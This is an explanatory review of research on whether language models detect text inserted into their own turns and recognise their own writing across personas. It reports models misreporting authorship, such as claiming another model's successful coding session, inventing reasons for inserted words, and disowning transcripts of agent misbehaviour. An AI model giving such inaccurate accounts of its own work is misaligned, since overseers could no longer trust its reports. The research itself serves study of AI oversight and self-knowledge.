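A model that backs away from an inserted threat may be reacting to the threat rather than the insertion. Wang and colleagues therefore built their main test from low-stakes choices, such as whether to grow tomatoes or herbs on a balcony. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 such questions, and about 1,500 remained after duplicates were removed. The researchers put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept it only if the model made the same choice every time. Claude Opus 4.5 chose consistently on 652 questions.

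The researchers then inserted text favoring the other option, either as reasoning, as the opening words of the answer, or as a complete earlier turn. After the model continued, they told it that some of its earlier content might have come from someone else. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

In the main version, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, in a separate request that told it which option to argue for. Most recognition studies would count such text as the model's own, but here the correct answer was "not me" because the model had not produced it in this conversation.

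Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 34% of the inserted reasoning, 35% of the inserted openings and 9% of the inserted turns. It never gave that answer for unaltered text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, answering "not me" for 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the inserted openings, but for at most 4% of its genuine text. Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) almost never answered "not me". Comparisons between models are rough because each model had its own set of questions.

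These rates depend heavily on the prompt's wording. A prompt that let Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning from 72% to 96%. One that explained how insertion works and listed signs to look for raised it to 86%. Both prompts also raised its accuracy on inserted turns from near chance to around 70%. Asking only whether it had written every word, without mentioning insertion, lowered accuracy for every kind of text. The 9% to 35% range is therefore closer to a lower bound on what Opus 4.5 can detect, although the prompt that lists signs also gives the model information it would otherwise have to work out itself.

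A warning at the start of the conversation had a similar effect. It raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points, but when Opus 4.5 had written the earlier turn itself, its final answer also departed from that turn more often, 12% of the time instead of 1%.

### Changing course without noticing

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model's final position departed from the inserted text, which they call resistance. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 resisted an insertion without noticing it, or noticed one without resisting.

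| Inserted text | Answered "not me" but kept to the inserted position | Answered "me" but abandoned the inserted position |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Across all eight models, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

In one trial, the inserted turn praised manicured lawns, and the user then asked for a final answer. Opus 4.5 switched to its usual choice, a wildflower garden. It explained the change by saying that its first answer, which it had not actually written, had "leaned toward what's conventionally valued". When asked who wrote that answer, it said "me".

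Resistance depends mostly on whether the inserted text supports the model's own preference. For Opus 4.5, the odds of abandoning the text's position were 32 times higher when the text opposed the model's preference than when it supported it. The odds of answering "not me" were only 1.7 times higher, which would raise a detection rate of 20% to about 30%. The large effect on resistance is partly built into the measure, because to depart from text that supports its preference, a model would have to give up a choice it had made seven times out of seven. A model can also return to a steady preference without recognizing who wrote the inserted text, so resistance alone is poor evidence of recognition.

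The two measures diverged further on more serious questions, a set of 331 items about ethics, such as whether it is acceptable to wake a niece for school, and about statements a model might endorse. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. After an inserted turn had condemned waking the niece, the model reversed the verdict but treated the inserted words as its own mistake, describing its first response as "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

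### What gives an insertion away

Wang and colleagues tested the role of style by having other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its arguments. Rephrasing raised the odds of detection by a factor of 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 23 for Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash showed no such effect. Rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance in any model.

They also made the inserted text sound more like the model by having each model write new insertions after seeing five of its own ordinary replies. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning, and to zero for inserted openings and earlier turns. Sonnet 4.5's rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. The same model had written both versions, so the models had mainly been detecting the difference in style between text written to order and their normal replies.

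Comparing the text with the answer the model was about to give also seems to have contributed little when the question allowed no reasoning. The imitations still argued for the option that the model would not have chosen, so such a comparison should have revealed the mismatch.

Some models missed even absurd changes of style. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the insertions as pirate talk, shouting in capital letters, or "uwu" speech, a cute internet style with stutters and w's in place of r's. The table shows how often each model answered "not me".

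| Model | Pirate | Capitals | Uwu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2% | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 55.5% | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7% | 19.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4% | 3.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-coder | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

DeepSeek V3 claimed all 2,076 pirate texts. It presumably represents the difference between pirate talk and its usual prose, so its answers may reflect a habit of claiming whatever text appears in its turn. Such extreme text could also lead a model to play along. Gemma 3 27B seemed unable to detect anything in the main test, but it disowned nearly all the uwu texts, so a chance score on the main test doesn't mean a model can't detect differences in style.

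Opus 4.5 gave different reasons for its verdicts depending on what was inserted. For inserted reasoning, it cited the structure of the reply in 97% of its explanations, mostly a visible tag around the reasoning. The tag was there because the researchers couldn't write into the model's real reasoning and imitated it in the visible answer instead, where Opus 4.5 rarely uses such a tag for a casual question. For inserted openings, it cited an unfamiliar voice in 77% of its explanations and content in 57%, such as a claim to enjoy chewy gummies, which the model said it couldn't taste.

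For earlier turns, half of the explanations cited a contradiction between the turn and the final answer. The model can create this contradiction by resisting the inserted text and returning to its own preference. When asked about authorship, it then finds two conflicting answers. The same happened with one piece of inserted reasoning, which favored saltwater over freshwater before the model answered "freshwater". The model's stated reasons may not be what determined its verdict.

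### Coding sessions and chats

Longer transcripts contain more evidence of who wrote them, but also more that can mislead. Wang and colleagues had six models work through programming problems, carry out other tasks as agents and hold ordinary chats. Each model then read finished transcripts, some its own and some by other models, with all the assistant's messages placed in the reading model's own turn. The researchers worded the question about authorship in four ways, and the table gives the lowest and highest balanced accuracy across them.

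| Model | Programming | Other agent tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53–86% | 46–75% | 49–59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67–81% | 49–67% | 42–55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52–80% | 50–73% | 51–55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41–58% | 50–78% | 54–74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–57% | 47–53% | 50–51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48–52% | 50–52% | 44–61% |

No prompt wording was best for every model. On programming transcripts, asking the model to reason first raised the accuracy of Opus 4.6 from 54% to 78% but lowered that of Opus 4.5 from 80% to 52%. The researchers left out transcripts by other Claude models when testing a Claude model, so these scores don't show whether Claude models can tell their own transcripts from those of other Claude models.

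Success was one cue that misled Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. Both claimed successful programming sessions as their own more readily than failed ones, much as models in other tests claim the better of two texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro even claimed a session by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended with passing tests, saying "I remember the whole thinking process". Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned nearly every programming session, including most of its own successful ones.

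The testing software introduced another cue by adding a tag to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. The models received the tag as part of the text, but the viewer that people used to read the transcripts didn't show it. Opus 4.5 cited the tag as a sign of insertion. With the tag present, Opus 4.5's attribution rate shifted by 24 points on chats and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on programming transcripts. An experimenter who relied on the viewer could have mistaken part of this effect for self-recognition.

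Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of a further set of transcripts in which an AI agent had behaved badly. This figure is hard to interpret because there were no transcripts of Opus 4.5's own misbehavior to compare with. A model that disowned all bad behavior, including its own, would score at least as high.

To compare models on equal terms, the researchers also took 198 existing conversations and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. Fourteen models estimated the probability that the turn was an insertion. Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.80, followed by three other Claude models and GPT-5.2 at 0.66. GPT-4o scored 0.43, so it tended to give the replacements a lower probability of being insertions than the originals.

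The tested models had not written the original turns, so this test measures whether they can tell if a turn fits the rest of the conversation. In one conversation about crime near an address in Richmond, Virginia, the assistant's replies were short and casual, and one was replaced with a formal list of resources written by GPT-4o mini. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of an insertion at 85% because of the change in style. GPT-4o mini put it at 10% and judged the turn consistent with the rest. The scoring counts GPT-4o mini's answer as an error, even though it had written the inserted turn itself.

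### When nobody asks

Wang and colleagues gave the same 14 models these conversations again and asked them only to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned tampering unprompted, and each did so in fewer than 1% of its replies. Claude Sonnet 4 continued the conversation about Richmond in the formal style of the inserted turn. In another conversation, about Holocaust denial, the researchers had inserted a paragraph about a software tool. When asked, Sonnet 4 was 100% certain that the paragraph had been inserted, but it didn't mention the paragraph when it continued the conversation.

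A March 2026 forum post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had already reported the same pattern. *Prefill awareness*, by Africa, Souly and colleagues, described the ability as shallow, inconsistent across models and datasets, and rarely spontaneous.

A model's failure to mention an insertion is therefore weak evidence that it cannot detect one. A correct answer when asked is also weak evidence that the model had already noticed the insertion, since it may have examined the text only because of the question. The newest models in the June study were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and the rates could be quite different for the leading models of late 2026.

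### An inserted word and an earlier intention

Unlike the tests so far, which changed the text, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, kept the text fixed and changed the model's earlier activations. The experimenter asked Claude Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident.

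The model could reach that verdict by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have written, or by using what its network had already computed, including its prediction of the reply. If it uses those stored computations, changing them should change the verdict even if the text stays the same.

Lindsey made a vector for each word by recording the model's activations on a prompt about the word and subtracting the average for many other words. In a new run, he added the vector for "bread" while the model processed the sentence before the inserted reply. Opus 4.1's responses then often described "bread" as intentional and included a made-up reason why the word had come to mind.

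Across 50 random pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching vector clearly reduced how often the model called the word an accident. A vector for some other word did not have a similar effect, and neither did adding the matching vector after the reply, while the model was reading the question about it. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the vector had not replaced the text it was reading.

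The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in most older Claude models. It peaked at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. In another experiment, where the model had to report an injected concept, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through. This suggests that the two tasks rely on different mechanisms. Lindsey proposes that some attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, compare the reply with the model's earlier prediction.

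The model could produce this result without storing an intention in any rich sense. Adding the vector for "bread" may make the network's representation of the sentence itself relate to bread. The word would then look like a natural response to that sentence, whoever gave it. Lindsey used only one or a few prompts for each experiment and notes that the vectors may carry meanings besides the intended one.

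### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, raise doubts about a related experiment, and these doubts bear indirectly on this one. In that experiment, the researcher tells a model that a "thought" may have been injected into its activations, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

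Both models detected some injections and never claimed one when there was none. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies. But it named the right concept in at most 14%, and three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The wrong guesses weren't related to the injected concept, though they should have been if the model had partial access to the content. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is.

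That mechanism alone can't explain the result with "bread". A signal that only detected a disturbance would respond to any vector, but whether the model accepted the inserted word depended on using the right one. The two findings are compatible if a network can compare a particular word with its earlier activations but can't put the content of those activations into words.

In a variation, Lederman and Mahowald inserted the concept word into the model's turn, so that its reply to the researcher's explanation was "Bread." instead of "Ok." Without an injection, neither model ever reported an injected thought, so an odd word in a model's own turn is not enough to make it report every kind of interference. The models might still have disowned the word if they had been asked about it rather than about thoughts.

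The results of their control questions are a stronger reason for caution. At many layers, the injected models were about as likely to report an injection in another model as in themselves. At one setting where the two questions gave different results, Qwen also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald had interpreted the difference between the two questions as evidence of direct access to internal states. They lost confidence in that interpretation when a longer version of the question about the model itself also produced few detections at early layers.

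A similar control would help with the inserted word. A second speaker in the conversation could say "bread" after the same sentence, and the model could judge whether that speaker had meant to say it. If the matching vector also made the second speaker's word seem intentional, the model would be checking whether the word suits the sentence, not whether the model itself had been about to say it.

### A topic chosen before the first word

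A model can compare the words in its turn with an earlier intention only if it settles on something before it writes. G. and Lindsey looked for these early commitments with eight pairs of prompts, including the haggis pair. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open, for example by asking for any food, and the other named a topic. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered each open prompt 50 times, its answers in all eight subjects were concentrated on far fewer topics than the base model's.

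They then began the reply with words such as "Haggis is" and measured the entropy of the model's predictions over roughly the next 300 tokens. For all eight subjects, the post-trained model's entropy was higher when these words followed the open prompt than when they followed the prompt that named the subject. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because an opening about haggis narrows down an open-ended request.

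G. and Lindsey attribute the higher entropy to a conflict with the topic the model had chosen. The two conditions also differ in how much the prompt specifies about the reply, although that difference was the same for the base model. A useful comparison would be to start the reply with the model's own favorite topic. If the conflict raises entropy, entropy should stay low in that case.

The model could also report such insertions. G. and Lindsey told it that there was a 50% chance that the start of its answer came from researchers, and asked it to answer the question, examine its answer and give a verdict. To find out what the verdict depends on, they edited the model's cache, which stores two lists of numbers, known as keys and values, for each token at every layer. Later tokens draw on these lists. The researchers replaced the entries for the user's prompt with those from the other prompt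 in the pair, leaving the visible text unchanged.

Editing the stored prompt reversed the verdict in both directions. When the model had freely chosen a food and the researchers replaced the stored prompt with the one about haggis, the model wrongly concluded that someone had inserted its opening. This happened in all eight subjects, though not always with the same timing. The researchers tested the reverse in the five subjects where short insertions reliably triggered detection. They inserted an opening about haggis, then changed the stored prompt to match it. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

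These edits replace the request along with any intention the model formed in response to it. After the first edit, the model in effect has a question about haggis followed by an answer about some other food, which would look wrong to any reader. The edits therefore show that the verdict depends on how well the reply matches the stored prompt, but they don't isolate the model's choice of topic. The unedited trials are better evidence for a stored choice, because the model flagged haggis even though it was a good answer to a request for any food. Even there, the model might have noticed the abrupt opening, since its own answers can begin by announcing the concept it has chosen to explain.

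The verdict doesn't seem to rely on the surprise signal that affects entropy. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the edit into a part along the internal directions for surprise and entropy, and the remainder. The first part alone did not change the verdict, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. Those directions probably account for only a small part of any such edit, so a random part of equal size would have been a helpful control.

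The edit also worked when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to examine what it had written. By then the network had already processed every token of the answer, along with any surprise those tokens caused, so the comparison that decided the verdict must have happened during the examination. If other models work the same way, many of them may not check their turn against an earlier intention until a question calls for it, which would help explain why they so rarely mention an insertion unprompted.

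## Does recognition belong to the model or to the persona it plays?

The answer depends on how one measures recognition. When several models adopt the same persona, each still predicts its own text more confidently than the others' text, so this difference in confidence comes at least partly from the network. But when a model is asked who wrote a text, its answer depends heavily on the persona it is playing, and it denies writing much of what the same network wrote as other personas. The evidence on these answers comes from one 2024 model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

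### Twenty-three judges, one network

The pirate summaries that the Assistant labeled as not its own come from a larger experiment in which G. told Llama to adopt 22 personas in turn, including a librarian, a professor, a robot, a samurai, a valley girl and Shakespeare. Each instruction was a short sentence, "You are" followed by the persona. Under each persona, the model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles.

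The same model then judged all the summaries, once under each persona and once as the Assistant. G. recorded the model's probability of answering "Me" rather than "Someone else" when asked who had written a summary. The summaries appeared in the user's message, so the role marker did not indicate that the model had written them. Li and colleagues had varied only this marker.

The result is a grid of 23 judges by 22 writers. The table shows six of the combinations. "Pirate" means the model playing a pirate. The Assistant's two figures come from a smaller panel of ten personas.

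| Judge | Writer | Average probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Librarian | 0.89 |
| Assistant | Pirate | 0.05 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.96 |
| Poet | Dragon | 0.18 |

One network wrote every summary in the grid, so all the values would be high if the judges recognized the network. If each judge recognized only its own persona's writing, the values would be high only where judge and writer match. The matching pairs do have high values, averaging 0.78, and each persona's text gets its highest value from the matching judge. But the judges also attribute a lot of other personas' text to themselves.

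The personas fall into two groups. In one, the Assistant, librarian, professor, robot, academic, alien, philosopher and teenager tend to claim one another's summaries as their own. In the other, the poet, pirate, dragon, samurai, wizard, valley girl and Shakespeare do the same. Personas almost never claim summaries from the other group. Similarity between voices could explain the groups, but it can't explain why the pirate claims the dragon's text while the dragon mostly rejects the pirate's, because similarity is the same in both directions.

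With 30 summaries per writer, the individual values are rough. If the dragon's 0.30 came from 30 yes-or-no verdicts, its margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between 0.30 and 0.97.

A judge prompted with "You are a pirate" may take "Did you write this?" to mean "Would a pirate have written this?", which it could answer well without knowing anything about its own writing. A useful control would be to ask a different model which summaries sound like a pirate's. If that model picked the same summaries that the judge with the pirate prompt claimed as its own, the grid would mostly measure how well models recognize familiar voices.

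### What predicts the Assistant's answers

G. found that the Assistant's claims follow a quantity called the entropy gap:

ΔHₚ = H_Asst(text by p) − Hₚ(text by p)

The first term is the model's average next-token entropy when it reads persona p's summaries as the Assistant. The second is its average entropy when it reads the same summaries as p. Suppose the Assistant averages 1.6 nats on the pirate's summaries and the pirate averages 1.0. The gap is 0.6 nats. If the librarian's summaries give 0.8 and 0.7, the gap is only 0.1, so the Assistant should claim the librarian's work more often. (These numbers are invented.)

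Subtracting the persona's own entropy matters because some text, such as a sentence full of names and figures, is hard for anyone to predict. That entropy roughly indicates how hard the text is for a reader who expects the persona's voice, and subtracting it leaves the extra uncertainty that comes from reading the text as the Assistant.

Across the 22 personas, the gap had a correlation of −0.81 with the Assistant's claims, accounting for about two-thirds of the variation. The Assistant's answers about famous texts show that low entropy alone would not have worked as well in general.

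The distance between the personas' activations predicted the claims at least as well. G. averaged the model's activations under each persona's instruction, at layer 5 of 80, and measured how far each average lay from the Assistant's. This distance correlated with the Assistant's claims at −0.88 and with the entropy gap at 0.66. Its correlation with the claims stayed between 0.74 and 0.88 in magnitude throughout the network, so the relation doesn't depend on the choice of layer.

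All of these measures may reflect how theatrical a persona is. A pirate persona is far from the Assistant in the network's activations, its sentences leave the Assistant uncertain, and the Assistant denies having written them. The correlations don't show that the model uses any of these quantities when it answers. It can't directly read the second term of the entropy gap, because that term comes from a separate run in which the model plays the other persona.

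### The Assistant as a reference point

The same formula extends to other judges as Hₑ(text by g) − H_g(text by g), where e is the judge and g is the writer. It worked for judges close to the Assistant, with correlations of −0.81 for the professor, −0.80 for the academic and −0.76 for the librarian, but it predicted nothing for distinctive judges such as the pirate, the dragon and Shakespeare.

G. compared it with two other rules. Under the simplest, a judge claims whatever text it finds easy to predict. Under the other, a judge claims text that it finds easier to predict than the Assistant does:

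ΔH_A = H_Asst(text by g) − Hₑ(text by g)

An invented example with the pirate as judge shows how the three rules differ.

| | Dragon's text | Librarian's text |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's entropy | 1.5 nats | 0.7 nats |
| Pirate's entropy | 1.1 nats | 0.9 nats |
| Writer's own entropy | 0.8 nats | 0.6 nats |
| Pirate's entropy minus the writer's | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Assistant's entropy minus the pirate's | 0.4 | −0.2 |

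The pirate persona finds the librarian's text easier to predict than the dragon's, so under the simplest rule, which goes by predictability alone, it should claim the librarian's text first. Comparing the pirate's predictions with the writer's gives a difference of 0.3 nats for both texts, so this rule can't separate them. Only comparing the pirate's predictions with the Assistant's implies that the pirate will claim the dragon's text and disown the librarian's, as it tends to do in practice.

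For distinctive judges in the actual data, comparison with the Assistant was the best of the three predictors. It is also consistent with the lopsided pairs, since playing a pirate may make a dragon's grand speech much easier to predict, while playing a dragon may help little in predicting a pirate's nautical slang.

G. checked whether these relations could predict the claims of a judge left out of the analysis. Each prediction used either the judge's own entropy or its advantage over the Assistant, depending on the judge's distance from the Assistant. The predictions correlated with the actual claims at 0.47 on average, and their typical error was 22% smaller than that from always guessing the mean. The relations generalize to some extent, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

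To test whether any persona would serve as the reference, G. replaced the Assistant in the formula with each of the 22 personas and ranked all 23 candidates for every judge. The Assistant came in the top three for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, compared with about one of the eight expected by chance. The ranking doesn't show how large the differences were, and a top-three place can mean that one or two other personas predicted a judge's claims better.

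The Assistant was a poor reference for judges that resemble it, ranking between 15th and 22nd. This is unsurprising, since a librarian reads most text much as the Assistant does and so has little advantage over it to measure. G. also tried the base model as the reference for these judges, on the theory that the Assistant compares its voice with that of text in general. The base model ranked between 11th and 19th. No one yet knows what the Assistant itself compares a text with, if anything.

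Independent work on other models supports the idea that the Assistant has an unusual position among personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as they played up to 275 roles, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Along the main direction, the default Assistant was about 3% of the range from one end. Evaluators and consultants were near the Assistant, and bards and ghosts were at the opposite end. Along the next nine directions, the Assistant was in the middle of the range. Steering the models away from the Assistant's end of the main direction made them more likely to identify as someone else.

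Lu and colleagues didn't study authorship, but they found nearly the same main directions in Gemma's base model when it read the post-trained model's responses, so this arrangement seems to predate post-training. Their result also suggests a less interesting reason why distance from the Assistant predicts its claims so well. From one end of a line, you can locate something by its distance alone, but from the middle you also need to know which side it is on. Consistent with this, G. found that distance from the judge was a much weaker predictor for other personas, with an average correlation of −0.26.

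### A Bayesian hypothesis

G. suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the model performs something like the likelihood-ratio test on itself. In this account, the model starts with a probability for each persona it might be playing, and the system prompt puts most of the probability on one. As the model reads the text, probability shifts towards the personas that make the words more likely. If most of it stays on the active persona, the model answers "Me".

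This alone doesn't explain why a pirate persona would test a text against the Assistant rather than against the dragon persona that wrote it. G. answers that the network represents every persona as a change from the Assistant. The pirate instruction supplies one such change, and undoing it gives the Assistant. Nothing in the prompt supplies the change that would produce a dragon, so the Assistant is the only alternative available.

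But the same restriction should apply when the Assistant is the judge. The Assistant has no access to the pirate's predictions either, yet the entropy gap that predicts its claims depends on them. The gap might only be a proxy for how strange the text seems to the Assistant, but then the Assistant's judgments would need another explanation.

The measurements also don't match the hypothesis. A likelihood ratio depends on surprise, not entropy, and surprise can be high when entropy is low. A reader who is sure that the next word is "captain" has low entropy but is very surprised by "cap'n". G. calculated likelihood ratios for the personas' own texts, and they correlated with distance from the Assistant at 0.73. G. does not report how well these ratios predict authorship claims, which would be a more direct test.

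In a supporting experiment, Llama answered a question about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. measured the surprise of each answer under its original prompt and under a prompt for a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times higher under the assistant prompt, but the difference had narrowed by token 80. G. reads this as the model updating its belief about who is speaking. The result is consistent with that reading, but a model that only picks up a style from the preceding words would show the same decline without judging authorship.

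The first token in these curves had a surprise of 15 to 22 nats even under the prompt that produced the answer, which means the model gave it a probability below one in three million. A model would almost never sample such a token, so the formatting probably differed between writing the answer and reading it. This affects both curves and doesn't remove the gap between them.

### Steering the verdict

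G. also tested whether internal signals of uncertainty affect authorship claims, this time with the model as the Assistant. The test used 20 summaries by the model and 20 by people. Without intervention, the model gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones.

G. grouped activations by how uncertain the model would be one token later, and took the main direction along which the groups differed. Adding or subtracting this direction in the first 29 layers had a large effect, which depended on where in the conversation G. applied it.

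| Where G. steered | Strongly towards low entropy | Strongly towards high entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | "Me" at about 0.99 for both kinds of summary | "Me" at about 0.05 for both |
| Only before the summary | Human summaries rise from 0.16 to 0.71, own summaries change little | Claims fall |
| Only on the summary | Own summaries fall to about 0.06, human ones stay low | Own summaries fall to about 0.06, human ones stay low |

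Steering in either direction on the words of the summary made the model deny writing its own text, and never made it identify a human summary as its own, although one would expect those words to matter most. Much of the effect seems to come from a running average of entropy over the preceding context. When G. kept only the part of the direction related to that average, about 90% of the effect remained.

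At full strength, steering everywhere made the model give the same answer to both kinds of summary, so it changed the model's willingness to say "Me" and also erased its ability to tell the texts apart. G. reports no control using a random direction or an unrelated question, so some of the change could be a general disturbance. In the unedited model, no single measure of entropy or surprise correlated with the model's claims of authorship at more than about 0.58, and G. concludes that several signals contribute.

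These edits also don't settle whether the Bayesian hypothesis is true. They show that a signal related to entropy can control the model's verdict, but not that the model reaches that verdict by comparing two personas.

### The same costume on different networks

All the writers in G.'s grid were the same network, so it can't show whether a model playing a pirate distinguishes its own text from that of another model playing a pirate. G. and Lindsey tested this by measuring entropy instead of asking the models. They told five post-trained models to answer as pirates, then had each model read all five models' answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The same happened when all five played scientists. Sharing a persona therefore doesn't remove the differences between networks that lower a model's entropy on its own text.

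G. and Lindsey then used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct alone, with eight personas as writers and readers. Entropy was lowest when writer and reader were both the Assistant, a little higher when they shared another persona, and higher still when their personas differed. The base model showed a much weaker pattern. Switching to another model's text also always raised entropy, by an amount that depended on the models.

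Entropy therefore depends on both the network and the persona. Post-training sharpens the Assistant's predictions far more than a pirate's. This may explain the Assistant's advantage, which need not mean that the network identifies with the Assistant. Nobody has tested whether the five pirates can tell which of them wrote a given text, so it is unclear whether their lower entropy would help.

*what would it mean if assistants are privileged*, a 2026 post on the Substack of the AI welfare research group Eleos, calls a persona privileged if the model treats it differently from others, and dominant if its traits appear when the model writes in other voices. In the post's informal trials, two models wrote the user's side of a conversation. Qwen 3 32B mostly sounded like a human user but sometimes used the "hmm" found in its own written reasoning. Gemma 4 31B often repeated one word endlessly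 or began answering as the assistant. The post says there isn't enough evidence yet to draw conclusions.

G.'s results show privilege, at least in Llama, but little sign of dominance. If the Assistant's habits showed strongly in every persona's writing, we might expect the Assistant to claim some of the pirate's text as its own, and it almost never does. The habits could still be present in that text without affecting the model's answers.

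### Authorship and resemblance

One of the two findings by G. that matter most for characters is that the Assistant disowns text from its own network when the voice is different enough from its own. The personas' voices can cause this, but so can a high sampling temperature. At temperatures up to 1, the Assistant claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, but it disowned them when G. raised the temperature to 2.5 or more.

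Second, the Assistant claims to have written text that it did not write. It claimed the base model's summaries about as confidently as its own. It also claimed another set of off-policy summaries, but correctly rejected human-written ones. Authorship by the same network is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the Assistant to claim a text.

The pattern makes sense if the Assistant is a character that the network simulates, as Marks and colleagues think, because the model then answers for the character. These one-sentence news summaries can't show whether the same holds in fiction. If it does, a model speaking as a wizard might claim the samurai's lines and deny writing the plain narration around them, although it generated both.

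## Could a generated character detect that the same model wrote its surroundings?

Nobody has shown that a generated character can detect that the same model wrote its surroundings. Characters in generated stories sometimes say that a machine is writing them, but training data contain many stories about simulated worlds, so a model can produce such lines without detecting anything. In theory, an ideal base model would rarely assign a high probability to a machine having written its text, but real models differ from the ideal in ways that make detection possible. An assistant model can usually infer from the chat format that it is writing the story, which leaves less for a character to detect.

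### From a trace to a conclusion

Suppose a detective in a generated story works out that a language model wrote the manor he is investigating, and that the same model produces his own words. The table breaks this discovery into five steps.

| Step | Finding that supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The story contains a usable trace of its author | Strong models can name the company behind most stories by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | A test on long stories with many voices |
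| The network computes that trace while writing | Post-trained models' predictions are more certain after their own answers | A way to rule out familiarity, and any such gap in base models |
| The result affects what the detective says | Editing the internal role mark changes how a model plays a guessing game | A signal traced into a fictional character's lines |
| The detective concludes that a model wrote his world | GPT-3 sometimes described its own repetitive text as a language model's | A controlled test, with a character as the speaker |
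| The detective concludes that the model producing him wrote it | Some models call an inserted reply "not me" when asked | A test that separates the model from others with a similar style |

The detective could also say that a model wrote his world even if none of this happened. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence. The statement must refer to the system producing it, and the state it reports must have helped cause the statement. The detective's "I" normally refers to the detective rather than to the model. His remark meets the causal condition only if the network detected its own authorship and that detection helped produce the remark. If so, he should at least be less likely to make the remark when someone else wrote the description of the manor.

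### Characters who suspect they are in a story

Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes some of the best-known examples, GPT-3 stories in which characters gradually realize that some kind of fiction engine is writing them. According to janus, who generated the stories, this happens most often after the model makes a mistake, such as giving a character in Victorian times a cell phone. The model then continues the story as if a human author had included the phone on purpose. Such an author might be writing about a dream or a simulation, so the characters start to discuss whether their world is real. Their suspicion is close to the truth, although the model arrives at it by assuming a human author.

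Selection makes such examples look more impressive. One is a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction in which Professor Quirrell describes a magical book that contains many versions of a story, with spirits that exist only on its pages. To produce the passage, janus used Loom, a tool that shows alternative continuations and lets the user choose among them, and then picked a favorite result. Astral Codex Ten quoted the best parts and called the example a rigged demo.

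Chakrabarti (2023), in *Situational awareness example*, reports similar sessions with the base model code-davinci-002. Characters sometimes abruptly asked whether they were in a simulation, but they rarely pursued the idea or acted on it. Chakrabarti points out that films such as *The Matrix* and philosophical arguments about simulation give a model plenty of material to draw on. In another session, two characters from Stanisław Lem's fiction planned an attack on the simulation in one continuation, but the prompt had already had them announce that they were simulated. Chakrabarti describes the observations as weak hunches.

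GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating a sentence and then wrote that the text was an example of a language model's output. This is a better candidate for detection, though it involves no character. The loop was real evidence that a machine wrote the text, and it probably caused the statement, since GPT-3's training data included discussions of GPT-2 that quoted such loops. In the example that Astral Codex Ten quotes, however, the text named the wrong model, GPT-2.

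### The limit for an ideal base model

Probability theory limits how often a base model could detect its own authorship if it predicted text perfectly coherently. Such a model doesn't know who wrote a document, so it averages over the possibilities. Let b be its current belief that a machine is the author, and let p_M(w) and p_H(w) be the probabilities of the next word w if the author is a machine or a human. The model's prediction is

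p(w) = b p_M(w) + (1 − b) p_H(w)

After seeing w, the model updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′ = b p_M(w) / p(w)

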